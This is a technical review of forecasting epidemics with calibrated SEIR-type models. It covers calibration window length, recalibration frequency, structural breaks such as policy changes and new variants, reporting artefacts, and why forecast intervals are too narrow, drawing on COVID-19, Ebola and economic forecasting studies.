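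Tests of identifiability usually solve the model's equations and add independent random noise to each day's value, as in the New York simulation. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (Mattamira and Feldman, 2025) compared this method with 1,000 fully stochastic SIR epidemics for each of 16 parameter combinations. The stochastic epidemics varied more, especially before the peak, and chance differences at the start carried over into the following days. Independent noise made the parameters look easier to estimate than they were. The effect should be strongest in small populations, because chance differences mostly average out in a city with thousands of cases.

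### Where the uncertainty shrinks

Forecasts made closer to the peak tend to be more accurate, because slowing growth shows how far the susceptible population has been depleted and an error in r has fewer days to compound. In *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models*, Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024) calculated the full probability distribution of an SIR epidemic with fixed parameters, so all the uncertainty came from chance. The distribution was widest around the peak. Once the early risk of fade-out had passed, forecasts started closer to the peak had narrower distributions. Computer memory limited the calculation to a population of 100, which exaggerates the role of chance but probably doesn't change the pattern.

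Forecasts of an outbreak's final size also become more certain as it progresses. Holme and Takaguchi (2014), in *Time evolution of predictability of epidemics on networks*, simulated outbreaks among 2,500 people and restarted each one 1,000 times from successive points. The standard deviation of the final size fell at least exponentially with time, partly because the final size is certain once an outbreak has died out. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika epidemic converged once the data ran slightly past the turning point, but much of the epidemic has already happened by then.

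The end date can stay uncertain weeks after the peak. When Castro and colleagues repeated their calibration three weeks after the Spanish peak, the forecast dates for active cases falling below 1,000 still spanned about three months. This is almost inevitable when infections decline slowly, because a small error in the rate of decline moves the end date by weeks or months. If infections shrink by 2% a day, a hundredfold fall takes about 230 days, but at 1.5% it takes about 307 days and at 2.5% about 184.

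Some forecasts predict an outbreak's final extent rather than its path, so they have no horizon in the usual sense. *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic* (Pérez-Reche, Neri and colleagues, 2012) estimated the probability that an outbreak would eventually cross a whole population, using a soil fungus spreading across a grid of nutrient dots in a laboratory. In the model, the final state depends only on the chance that an infected site ever passes the fungus to its neighbour, so errors about timing don't affect the prediction. Simple methods did at least as well as elaborate ones. The approach should also work for human diseases that leave lasting immunity, but the result depends on transmissibility, which is hard to estimate from early case counts. It is also most useful during the first few cases, while the outbreak may still die out by itself.

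It can also be easier to forecast whether an epidemic will happen than how large it will be. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) cites research on meningitis in which the Harmattan, a seasonal wind, predicted the timing of epidemics well but not the number of cases.

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, tried to measure predictability without an epidemic model. They used permutation entropy, which depends only on how neighbouring values rank by size. Three successive weekly counts can be ranked in six ways, such as rising throughout. If all six are equally common, as in random noise, the normalised entropy is 1 and the predictability, defined as one minus the entropy, is 0. If only one ever occurs, the predictability is 1. In weekly records of nine diseases in US states, including measles,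 influenza and whooping cough, most single outbreaks were predictable by this measure, but predictability fell as the series grew longer.

That result is encouraging for single waves, but it doesn't show much about how many days ahead a forecast will stay accurate. The measure ignores magnitude, so a steady rise scores a perfect 1 whether cases grow by 2% or 200% a week, even though the error in r still compounds. Predictability also falls over longer series, but for a different reason than the limits at constant β. Scarpino and Petri attribute this fall to changes in the process itself, such as vaccination and shifting contact patterns. In Texas, the entropy of the measles series rose significantly shortly after the first vaccine was introduced.

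## How much data to calibrate on

Calibrating on more days of data gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate r, because random errors in the daily counts partly cancel out. But the extra days are older, and if transmission has changed since then, including them adds error because they come from conditions that no longer apply.

With a rolling window of 28 days, a forecaster who recalibrates every Monday adds the latest seven days and drops the oldest seven. An expanding window keeps the oldest days, so one that starts on 1 March is 31 days long at the end of March and 122 days long at the end of June. Some models fall between the two, using the whole history but giving each stretch its own transmission rate, so the forecast depends mainly on the last stretch.

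### Noise against outdated data

While few people are immune and β is steady, the logarithm of daily cases follows a straight line with slope r. A forecaster can therefore estimate r by fitting a line to log cases with least squares. If the noise on different days is independent and has a standard deviation of σ on the log scale, the standard error of the slope from n daily points is

s = σ√(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

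This is the usual formula for the standard error of a slope, σ/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², applied to n consecutive days. Doubling the window divides s by about 2.8 because the window then has more points and spans a longer time. Chance alone causes 20% noise when an agency records about 25 cases a day. With that much noise, s is 0.038 per day for a 7-day window, 0.013 for 14 days and 0.005 for 28 days. If the slope is off by one standard error, the forecast error reaches 10% after 2.5 days, 7 days and 20 days respectively.

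Now suppose the growth rate changed by an amount Δ, k days before the end of the window. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the growth rates on all the days in the window. The weights follow the parabola 6u(1 − u), where u runs from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at the end, so the middle days count most and the latest day counts for almost nothing. Adding up the weights of the last k days gives the share of the change that the fit has absorbed:

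a = f²(3 − 2f), with f = k/n

One week after the change, a 28-day window has absorbed about 16% of it, a 14-day window half and a 7-day window all of it. The part not yet absorbed, (1 − a)Δ, is a bias in the estimate of r. Combined with the noise, it gives a typical total error of

√(s² + (1 − a)²Δ²)

| Window | s | Share absorbed after a week | Total error, Δ = 0.01 | Total error, Δ = 0.03 | Total error, Δ = 0.10 |
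|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.038 | 100% | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 14 days | 0.013 | 50% | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| 28 days | 0.005 | 16% | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.085 |

The 28-day window has the smallest error for changes below about 0.018 per day, the 7-day window for changes above about 0.071 per day, and the middle-length window for changes in between. With the London latent and infectious periods and an R(t) that starts at 1.5, the 28-day window is best if R(t) falls no lower than about 1.37, and the 7-day window is best if it falls below about 1.

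None of the windows gives a good forecast after the large change. An error of 0.038 in r makes a 14-day-ahead forecast wrong by a factor of about 1.7, and an error of 0.085 makes it wrong by a factor of more than 3.

The thresholds are proportional to the noise, so with 10% noise instead of 20%, the 7-day window is best for changes above 0.035. A large country with smooth counts can therefore use a shorter window than a small town. The week in this calculation starts when the change shows up in the data, so if hospital admissions lag infections by ten days, it ends 17 days after the lockdown began.

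The best calibration window can start before the change, even when the forecaster knows its exact date. For a change of 0.10 seven days ago, a 9-day window has a total error of 0.029, against 0.038 for a 7-day window, because the two extra days reduce noise more than they add bias. For a change of 0.03, the best window is 13 days. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before a break can also reduce the error of regression forecasts.

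Growth rates also drift gradually. If r changes by c per day, the fitted slope equals the growth rate at the middle of the window, so the estimate is n/2 days out of date and wrong by cn/2. Minimising the total error gives a best window of

n = (72σ²/c²)^(1/5)

If R(t) falls steadily from 1.5 to 1 over 30 days, c is about 0.0024 per day, and the best calibration window with 20% noise is 14 days. Because the window's length depends on a fifth root, it is fairly insensitive to the inputs. Halving the noise shortens it only to about 10 days.

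The estimate from an expanding window responds more slowly to a change as the window grows. With 80 days of data, it reflects only 2% of the change after one week and 28% after four weeks, by which time the estimate from a 28-day rolling window reflects all of it.

The formula for s also makes long windows look better than they are, because it assumes independent noise. Chance rises in infections carry forward into later days. If all the noise did so, log cases would take a random step each day on top of the trend, and doubling the window would divide the standard error by only about 1.4. Weekend dips in reporting aren't independent noise either. A ten-day window contains two, three or four weekend days depending on when it starts, so windows of whole weeks are safer.

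### Tests on real epidemics

Bhatia, Lassmann and colleagues (2021), in *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping of the risk*, varied the window length in forecasts of the 2013–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. They took case counts from ProMED and HealthMap, two services that collect outbreak reports from the internet, and compared them with the World Health Organization's later records. Their model, which is not an SEIR model, calculates each day's expected cases from earlier cases, a reproduction number and the distribution of times between successive cases in a chain of infection. They divided the epidemic into windows of equal length, estimated one reproduction number per window for each of the three worst-affected countries, and assumed the last value would persist. They made a new forecast every seven days.

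Forecasts were moderately better with shorter calibration windows. The main results use a two-week window, which covers a different number of generations of infection depending on the disease. It covers about one generation for Ebola, for which the mean time between successive cases was 14.2 days, and more than two for COVID-19 with the London periods.

Forecasts calibrated on short windows were still unreliable. The 95% intervals contained 58% of weekly counts one week ahead, 49% two weeks ahead, 42% three weeks ahead and 45% four weeks ahead. Coverage was 67% when the epidemic was stable, 40% when it was declining and 31% when it was growing. The model overpredicted during growth and underpredicted during decline. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that control measures lowered transmission after the forecast date in the growing phase, and that people may have relaxed them too early in the declining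 phase. Averaging over the last two weeks would also cause errors in the same direction, because the estimate would lag behind a changing reproduction number.

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) used both types of window on three US waves of COVID-19. It calibrated ten models, including an SEIR model with constant parameters, to rolling windows of 10 days and to expanding windows that grew from 30 to 80 days, with six forecasts per wave for each type. The table gives the SEIR model's average weighted interval score over the next ten days (lower is better) and its skill against a persistence forecast made on the same dates.

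| Wave | Window | Weighted interval score | Skill against persistence | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2020 | 10 days | 8,754 | −29% | 95% |
| June–September 2020 | 30–80 days | 5,616 | +16% | 77% |
| November 2020–February 2021 | 10 days | 25,410 | −16% | 98% |
| November 2020–February 2021 | 30–80 days | 28,850 | −27% | 58% |
| July–October 2021 | 10 days | 46,227 | +2% | 55% |
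| July–October 2021 | 30–80 days | 39,844 | +14% | 42% |

The longer windows gave better scores in two waves and worse scores in the other. The two designs apparently started their forecasts on different dates, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. Skill is a fairer measure because it compares the model with a persistence forecast for the same dates, but it gives the same ranking in each wave.

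With 20% noise, estimating the growth rate r from a 10-day window gives a standard error of 0.022 per day. If the true growth rate is smaller than that, meaning a doubling time of more than a month, assuming no growth gives better forecasts on average. This probably explains why simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line at a weighted average of recent counts, scored better than the SEIR model in all three waves when both used 10-day windows. With the longer windows, the SEIR model scored better in the first and third waves.

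Coverage was lower with the longer windows in every wave. Karami and colleagues made their intervals by adding 20% random noise to the calibration data 300 times and refitting the models each time. A long window averages this noise away, so the fitted curves nearly coincide and the intervals are narrow even when the model is wrong. In the winter wave, the average width of the SEIR intervals fell from about 207,000 cases a day to 71,000. The central forecast's typical error was slightly smaller with the longer windows, so the interval score was worse because the intervals were too narrow.

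Constant parameters apparently could not describe 30 to 80 days of those epidemics. In the winter wave, the 95% intervals contained 80% of the calibration data with 10-day windows, but only 46% with the longer ones. The SEIR model also lost its advantage further ahead. With the expanding windows, its skill in the first wave was +16% over the next ten days but −14% over the next thirty.

All these results come from finalised counts. Late reports distort fits to short windows more than fits to long ones. In the earlier example of a level epidemic with an incomplete register, a line fitted to the last seven days shows admissions falling by about 12% a day, while a line fitted to the last 28 days shows them falling by only 1% a day. A forecaster using a short window has to correct for missing reports first.

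### Adaptive windows

Since the best length depends on changes that the forecaster can't see yet, some modellers let an algorithm choose it. In *Sequential time-window learning with approximate Bayesian computation*, Valeriano, Cintra and colleagues (2022) divided COVID-19 data from Brazil and six other countries into overlapping windows, each ending five days after the last. They fitted an SEIR model with an added group for deaths to each window. Like Rama and colleagues in their work on London, they kept the simulated epidemics that came close to the data, a method called approximate Bayesian computation.

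Their rule for the window length compares the fitting errors of the last two windows. If the error has not risen, the next window is five days longer, up to 50 days. If it has risen, the next window is five days shorter, down to 10 days, because a worse fit suggests the parameters have changed. The rule gave results similar to those of a fixed length, but the modellers did not have to pick one. It relies on how well the model fits past data, which is weak evidence of how well it will forecast.

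The other part of the method, using the posterior distribution from each window as the prior for the next, made more difference because estimates from a short window could also use information from earlier ones. For Brazil, this reduced the error of the fit by about two orders of magnitude and the error of ten-day forecasts by about one, compared with using flat priors for every window. Some of that gain was probably computational, because both versions kept 1,000 simulations per window, and a search that starts near the right answer makes better use of them.

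Valeriano and colleagues also fitted cumulative cases and deaths, which makes percentage errors look small. Their windows overlap, so the method counts the same data more than once. If a 30-day window moves forward five days at a time, each day of data enters six fits. Each fit treats the previous posterior as independent of the new window's data, although much of it came from the same days, so the final distribution is likely to be too narrow.

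In *Dynamic parameterization of a modified SEIRD model*, Davarci, Yang and colleagues (2023) moved a 7-day window one day at a time through data from five US states, starting in March 2020. For each day, they smoothed the parameter values by averaging those from every window containing that day. Most days fall in seven windows, but the latest day falls in only one, so the estimates closest to the forecast get the least averaging.

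They also added a penalty for parameter values that differed from the previous day's estimate. The parameters can swing widely between windows if the penalty is weak, and hardly change over the whole period if it is very strong. The strength of the penalty therefore has much the same effect as the length of the window, and the modeller still has to choose it. Davarci and colleagues tried four strengths for each state, then fitted smooth curves to the daily values and extended them past the last data point. They report accurate forecasts for two weeks.

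### How often to recalibrate

Recalibrating more often keeps the lead time short. A forecast calibrated six days ago has to extrapolate six days further than one calibrated today to predict the same date, so an error in r compounds for six more days.

However, a long window responds slowly even with frequent recalibration. After the growth rate changes, an estimate from a 14-day window reflects 12% of the change after three days, 50% after seven and 80% after ten. A forecaster who recalibrates daily will see a slight shift on the third day that is hard to tell from noise. Successive daily calibrations also share 13 of their 14 data points, so three similar results in a row are not independent confirmations.

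The modellers in these studies recalibrated daily, every five days, weekly or every ten days, but none of them tested how much the frequency mattered. Computing time can determine how often recalibration is practical. Bhatia and colleagues refitted the whole history for each forecast, which took about half an hour of processor time with 100 days of data and about 335 hours with 462 days. Fitting to a rolling window instead keeps the processor time roughly constant.

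### Does more data mean a longer horizon?

Adding earlier data to the calibration window lengthens the forecast horizon if β and the reported fraction stay steady from the start of the window to the date of the forecast. The time until the error reaches 10% then increases about eightfold when the window grows from 7 to 28 days. If either has changed, the older data bias the estimate and may shorten the horizon. Even when both are steady, extra data may not help much near the threshold between growth and decline, as Castro and colleagues found with their noiseless series.

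Forecasts usually improve when the calibration data end later, simply because the forecast then starts closer to the event. The best-documented example is *SUIHTER* (Parolini, Dede' and colleagues, 2021), which applies an Italian COVID-19 model of the same name to the autumn wave of 2020. Unlike an SEIR model, it has no exposed group. Its seven groups are susceptible, undetected, isolated at home, hospitalised, "threatened" (in intensive care), "extinct" (dead) and recovered people. Four of these correspond directly to figures that the Italian authorities published every day.

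The modellers calibrated on data from 20 August onwards and split the wave into phases, with a new phase starting four days after each major change in the rules. Four rates, including transmission, could differ between phases, and the rest were constant. For the forecast, they extended a straight line through the last two values of each changing rate.

Parolini, Ardenghi and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Dashboard for the Analysis of Italian COVID-19 Epidemic Data*, compared the model's forecasts of the peak with what happened:

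| Last day of data | Peak in hospital | Date | Peak in intensive care | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 33,176 | 19 November | 3,618 | 19 November |
| 18 November | 34,639 | 22 November | 3,989 | 25 November |
| Actual | 34,697 | 23 November | 3,823 | 25 November |

With data up to two weeks before the peak, the SUIHTER model's forecast peaks were 4–5% too low and four to six days too early. With data up to 18 November, the hospital forecast was almost exact. Parolini and colleagues report that, within a week of the peak, the model's error was under 1% in height and one day in timing. That is true for hospital patients, but the intensive-care forecast was 4% too high. SUIHTER also predicted the peaks much better than a quadratic curve fitted to the last ten days. For most quantities, it was more accurate than a method that stretched the shape of the spring wave to fit the autumn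 one.

Between the two forecasts, the calibration window grew only from 82 to 91 days, while the time left to the hospital peak shrank from 14 days to 5. The improvement therefore shows that forecasts are better close to the peak, but almost nothing about whether a longer window helps.

Parolini and colleagues also found that the model missed the peak if its data stopped more than 30 days earlier. This limit probably has more to do with policy than with the amount of data. Thirty days before the hospital peak was 24 October, and the government brought in the autumn's first major restrictions on 26 October, so earlier data could not show their effect.

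The 9 November forecast succeeded because transmission kept falling along the line the modellers had extended. In their calibration to the whole wave, the transmission rate was 0.345 per day in the second half of October and 0.275 in early November. A line through those values reaches about 0.21 by 19 November, when the calibrated rate was 0.178. The same procedure would have failed in December. The rate fell slightly from 0.210 to 0.193 over two phases, then rose to 0.306 as Italy relaxed its rules, and the model's reproduction number rose from 0.80 to 1.26. A forecaster on 10 December would have had a month more data than on 9 November, but the extended line would have predicted a further fall in transmission.

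## What a structural break does to a calibrated model

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a jump in the transmission rate β, that the fitted model does not represent. The upturn in Italy's transmission rate was a structural break for a model calibrated before December 2020.

Whether a change is a break depends on the model as well as on the epidemic. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) illustrates this with a series that follows one equation until a certain date and another afterwards. A model with constant parameters has a break on that date, but a model with extra terms that switch on then does not, because its parameters never change. The Italian model SUIHTER had a separate transmission rate for each phase of Italy's restrictions, so past policy changes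 were not breaks for it, but the next change was.

### Where breaks come from

Government policy causes the most visible breaks. In *EpiBeds*, Overton, Pellis and colleagues (2022) fitted an SEIR-based hospital model to English COVID-19 data and let β step to a new value on dates they picked in advance. They estimate that R(t) fell from 3.02 just before the lockdown of 24 March 2020 to 0.67 just after it. Immunity cannot explain the drop, because adjusting for it does not change the estimates.

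People also change their behaviour without orders. In the same model, R(t) drops in a single step from 5.87 to 3.02 on 13 March, before the lockdown. Overton and colleagues think that news coverage may have changed behaviour by then, but they also suspect errors in the early hospital records, and the higher figure is based on very few days of data. COVID-19 disrupted forecasts for other diseases too. In *Forecasting upper respiratory tract infection burden using high-dimensional time series data*, the forecasts were too high for about 15 weeks from early 2020, possibly because of public health measures and changes in when people sought medical care.

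A new variant can raise β and can also enlarge the susceptible group by escaping immunity to earlier variants. Yang and Shaman, in *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast*, count new variants among the main obstacles to forecasting several months ahead. In England, R(t) rose from 0.80 at the start of the November 2020 lockdown to 1.43 by 10 December, as the more transmissible Alpha variant spread and the lockdown ended.

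Immunity also wanes. Yair Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that Israelis aged 60 and over who were fully vaccinated in January had 1.6 times the rate of confirmed infection in July of those fully vaccinated in March. The basic SEIR model does not move people from the recovered group back to the susceptible one. Suppose 60% of a population is immune, 1% of immune people lose their immunity each week, and R(t) is 0.95. If few people catch the disease in the meantime, R(t) passes 1 in the fourth week without any change in β, and the shrinking epidemic starts to grow.

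Many respiratory viruses spread more easily in cold, dry weather, so a constant β calibrated in September is too low by December. In the US, the larger COVID-19 waves of 2020 to 2022 came in winter.

Changes in testing alter the reported fraction ρ but not transmission. In early September 2020 Poland restricted tests to people with four simultaneous symptoms, and in late October it relaxed the requirement to one symptom (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*). Case counts from before and after such a change are not comparable, so a growth rate calibrated on data that span it is biased.

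Steady total case numbers can also hide a break. German case numbers were roughly level in November 2020, and several models forecast that deaths would level off too. But cases kept rising among the oldest people, who are the most likely to die, and most models underpredicted deaths in late November and December. Bracher and colleagues suggest that this may be why models without age groups went wrong.

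### Changes that look like breaks

An SEIR model with a constant β predicts a peak once susceptible people run short, so a peak alone is not evidence of a break. The number of people already infected usually shows whether β has changed. If R(t) was 3 at the start, two-thirds of the population must lose their susceptibility before infections can peak under a constant β, so a peak after 5% have caught the disease means that β has fallen.

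Depletion can come much sooner if some people have far more contacts than others. In a sexual network, the people with the most partners tend to catch an infection early, and transmission slows once they are immune. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* tested several models on epidemics in London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. Models that allowed for little or no such slowing overpredicted before the peak in all five cities, most severely in New York. Models with the slowing built in were well calibrated, so the slowdown was a structural break only for models that didn't adequately account for it.

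With only a week or so of data after a change, noise can look like a structural break. If daily noise is 20%, the difference between growth rates estimated from two successive weeks has a standard error of about 0.054 per day. A real jump of 0.08 per day is only one and a half times the standard error, so a forecaster could easily miss it or mistake noise for a jump. With two weeks of data on each side of the change, the standard error falls to 0.019 and the same jump is about four times as large, which makes it easy to detect.

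A reporting artefact is a temporary error in the record, whereas a structural break lasts. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021), in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic time-series data*, report that the United Kingdom omitted almost 16,000 cases between 25 September and 2 October 2020 because of an obsolete spreadsheet format, then added them on 3 and 4 October. They estimate R(t) by dividing the cases of the last four days by those of the four days before. If a level epidemic has one day with 200 reported cases instead of 100, this ratio is 1.25 for four days and 0.8 for the next four. The British error made the estimate fall and then rise steeply, and it may have hidden real growth as the second wave was taking hold.

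Artefacts can also spread from one forecast to another. Chile revised its case data in 2020 but at first did not carry the revision back to earlier dates, so cases seemed to surge in mid-June. Deaths did not surge, but Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose model links deaths to cases, forecast that they would. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record. Only two teams in Bracher and colleagues' study, both Polish, corrected for this.

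Seasonality is the hardest case to classify because it changes β, but on a schedule. If a disease returns every winter, a model with a seasonal β has no structural break in December. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) combined a neural network with an epidemic model and forecast the next peak accurately in two US health regions with regular seasons. In two other regions, where the size of the peak changed abruptly, it forecast too low a peak.

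COVID-19 has been less regular. Yang and Shaman estimated how transmission should vary with humidity and temperature, and tested this seasonal term in forecasts up to 26 weeks ahead for ten US states. It improved forecasts between mid-October and mid-April. Over the rest of the year it made them worse on average, although it helped in the summer and autumn of 2020. Some later summer waves, such as the first Delta wave, came from new variants, which probably explains part of the difference.

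### The size of the error

Suppose the growth rate jumps from r to r + Δ at the forecast origin, and the forecaster continues at the old rate. Dividing the true number of infections h days ahead by the forecast gives

e^((r + Δ)h) / e^(rh) = e^(Δh)

This has the same form as the error from a badly estimated growth rate, but Δ is often much larger than a standard error. If infections switch from shrinking by 3% a day to growing by 5% a day, r rises from −0.03 to +0.05 and Δ is 0.08. The forecast is then too low by a factor of about 1.8 at 7 days, 3.1 at 14 days and 9.4 at 28 days. With the London latent and infectious periods, this break raises R(t) from 0.82 to 1.33.

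The error reaches 10% in a little over one day, compared with 9.5 days when β is steady and the growth rate is off by 0.01 per day.

A gradual rise in r also makes the forecast too low. If r rises evenly over ten days instead of in one step, the errors after those ten days are the same as if the whole jump had come five days later. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 2.1 at 14 days and 6.3 at 28 days.

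The formula leaves out the few days in which the exposed and infectious groups adjust to each other and the model settles to its new growth rate. It also leaves out the immediate effect of a jump in β, which raises new infections that day by the same percentage as β (62% in this example). After about four days, new infections settle on a path about 45% above the formula's, so the factors given here are too low for a sudden break.

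Forecasts of real epidemics cover both periods of steady transmission and breaks. Albani, Albani and colleagues (2022), in *Nowcasting and forecasting COVID-19 waves*, made daily forecasts for four places with an SEIR-type model. Their simplest method held β at the average of its last five daily estimates. For Chicago, the median error in total infections over the forecast period grew from 8% at 10 days to 80% at 90 days, and the upper end of the error's 70% interval grew from 18% to 588%. Only an overforecast can be off by more than 100%, so the worst misses came when the epidemic grew much less than forecast.

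### The delay before a break is visible

Hospital admissions show a break late. In EpiBeds, infection to symptoms takes 4.85 days on average and symptoms to admission another 5.2, about ten days in total. An admissions forecast made on the day of the break therefore looks right for about ten days, because patients admitted in that time were infected before the break. By day 28, actual admissions are e^(0.08 × 18), or about 4.2, times the forecast. This again ignores the settling period. Including the immediate jump in new infections would raise the ratio to about six.

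Forecasts made a few days later are worse. Until day ten the admissions data still show the old decline, and recalibrating to them gives the old growth rate again. The table gives the factor by which the forecast is too low.

| Days ahead | Made on the day of the break | Made 5 days later | Made 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 28 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.4 |

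Overton and colleagues argue that forecasts a few weeks ahead should not suffer much from new interventions, because these take weeks to affect admissions. This is true of a forecast made on the day of the intervention, but the delay does not protect a forecast made ten days later from admissions alone. Hospital managers will be using that later forecast when admissions start to rise.

Individual delays vary, so in practice the gap grows gradually. With the spread of delays in EpiBeds, a forecast made on the day of the break would be about 4% too low after a week and 13% too low on day ten, errors small enough to be mistaken for noise.

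A forecaster who knows about a policy change can adjust for it before its effect appears in the data, but new variants and changes in behaviour come without an announcement. When English policy had just changed or was about to, the EpiBeds team often submitted scenarios with a range of fixed reproduction numbers alongside its forecast. In Germany, forecasts by a panel of people adapted faster than many models when the curve flattened in November 2020. Bracher and colleagues point out that people can account for news of restrictions before the restrictions affect the counts.

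### Why older data do not help and intervals are too narrow

More data from before the break only improve the estimate of the old growth rate. If the growth rate r jumps by 0.08 at the forecast origin and the daily noise is 20%, lengthening the calibration window from 7 to 28 days cuts the total error in r only from 0.089 to 0.080. No amount of earlier data can bring it below 0.08. To estimate the new rate, the forecaster has to wait for data from after the break to fill the window.

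In *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, Temfack and Wyse (2025) simulated an epidemic among 50,000 people in which β stayed at 0.1 from day 41 to day 80, then rose to 0.29 by day 93. They fitted two models to the data up to day 79, a stochastic SEIR model and a statistical model in which past cases trigger new ones, and combined them in a weighted average. Neither the models nor their average anticipated the surge, although all three had followed the earlier data reasonably well and both models allowed transmission to change from day to day.

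A longer window also makes the prediction intervals narrower. With a 28-day window, uncertainty about r alone gives a 95% interval at 28 days ahead that extends a factor of about 1.3 above and below the central forecast. This interval is conditional on r staying the same, so it misses the true value after the break, which is 9.4 times the central forecast.

To achieve its stated coverage, a forecast interval has to account for the chance of a break. Suppose breaks of ±0.08 occur at random, on average once every 100 days, with upward and downward breaks equally likely. The chance of at least one is 7% in the next week and 24% in the next four weeks. Nominal 95% intervals that ignore breaks would then contain the true value just under 90% of the time at one week and about three-quarters of the time at four weeks, even if the model were otherwise perfect. To restore 95% coverage at four weeks,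 the interval would have to extend a factor of about six above and below the central forecast, instead of 1.3. An interval that wide is nearly useless for planning beds, which probably explains part of the reluctance to publish such intervals.

Doornik and colleagues observe that few measures of forecast uncertainty allow for unpredictable changes. Long-range forecasts of deaths in Brazil and the United Kingdom missed by very large margins, and the published intervals did not indicate that such large errors were possible. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that intervals were too narrow particularly when case numbers were changing rapidly.

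Even a mild, continuing change can have this effect. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) held β fixed from 17 July 2022, when β was still falling from its June peak. The two-week forecasts were slightly too high, and the 95% intervals contained between 79% and 93% of the observations, depending on the age group. Each group had only 14 days of observations, so one day changes its coverage by about 7 percentage points.

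After a structural break, wider intervals can still contain the true value when the central forecast misses it. In Temfack and Wyse's simulation, the SEIR model's wide 95% intervals for R(t) contained the true value throughout the surge because the model let β drift at random.

### Why turning points come first

Whether a model does worse than a naive forecast after a break depends on how the change in growth rate, Δ, compares with the earlier rate, r. On the log scale, the model's error after h days is |Δ|h, while the error of a persistence forecast, which holds incidence constant, is |r + Δ|h. The model therefore does worse than persistence when the growth rate changes sign or shrinks in magnitude by more than half. If r rises from 0.05 to 0.13 per day, the model's forecast is too low by a factor of 3.1 after two weeks, and the persistence forecast by a factor of 6.2. If r rises by the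 same amount from −0.03 to +0.05, the model's error is unchanged, but the persistence forecast is too low by a factor of only 2.

Damaging structural breaks tend to come at turning points in an epidemic. Governments impose restrictions when hospitals are filling up and lift them when cases are low, so the transmission rate β often falls while cases are growing and rises while they are declining.

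*The Quixotic Task of Forecasting Peaks of COVID-19* found this pattern in Austria, Germany, Italy and South Korea. Its models could forecast 20 to 30 days ahead when the epidemic was far from a peak, but every forecast of a peak failed, even with data up to five days before it. The main source of error was the change in β near the peak, which the modellers could estimate correctly only many days later. The projected peaks came closest to the real ones when the modellers calibrated the models on data up to ten days before the peak and assumed large reductions in β. This supports the view that the change in β was the main problem, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which reduction to assume.

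In Germany, most models overshot in the first half of November 2020, when cases levelled off after a partial lockdown and new testing rules. Growth fell and ρ changed at the same time, and nobody could cleanly separate the two effects using the case counts. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* held β at its last estimate for 14-day forecasts, which did poorly at a turning point in early August. A simple statistical model that extrapolated from past values of the series also did poorly, but its errors around the peak were smaller.

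### The economists' account of forecast failure

Economists have studied breaks in forecasting for decades. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, define forecast failure as a significant deterioration in performance relative to what the forecaster anticipated. They argue that a wrong model rarely causes it on its own. Their argument starts from an equation of the form

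y = θ + Σ bᵢ(zᵢ − κᵢ) + noise

where y is the quantity to forecast, θ its average, zᵢ the variables that influence it and κᵢ their averages. If a forecaster leaves out one of these variables, the forecasts become less precise, but they are right on average because the missing term averages zero. The model's past errors also give a fair idea of its future ones. If θ shifts to a new value θ*, the forecasts are wrong by θ* − θ on average, and remain so until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ. Castle and colleagues call this a location shift. It causes failure even if the model was exactly right beforehand, whereas changes in the bᵢ and κᵢ that leave the average of y alone make the errors larger without biasing them.

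The growth rate r is the average daily change in the logarithm of infections, and a jump in β shifts that average, which makes it a location shift. If r shifts by Δ and the model keeps the old value, the error in log infections grows by Δ each day, so after h days the forecast number of infections is off by a factor of e^(Δh). A change in the noise level gives the forecast intervals the wrong width but does not bias the central forecast.

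Clements and Hendry list seven sources of forecast error and identify location shifts after the forecast origin as the main cause of systematic failure. Past shifts that the model omits also bias the forecast, as happens when a long calibration window spans a change. According to Castle and colleagues, wrong data at the forecast origin also bias the forecast because they act like a location shift. An incomplete register of recent admissions can therefore produce the same kind of error as a real fall in transmission.

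Many economic models have a built-in equilibrium and keep correcting towards the old one after a shift, so their errors have the same sign period after period. An SEIR model with a constant β makes similar errors when it is calibrated on an expanding window. One remedy is to replace the long-run average growth with the latest observed growth. Castle and colleagues compare this to insurance because it makes forecasts noisier in quiet times but helps them recover faster after a shift.

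The same group applied this thinking to COVID-19 in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2021). Their forecast of total deaths in Italy, made with data up to 5 March 2020, failed within two days, when deaths rose well above its 80% interval. The forecast made one day later already followed the new path. They did not predict the break, and do not claim that anyone could have. They say that a large error is common when a shift arrives, but that a forecaster can avoid a run of errors after it.

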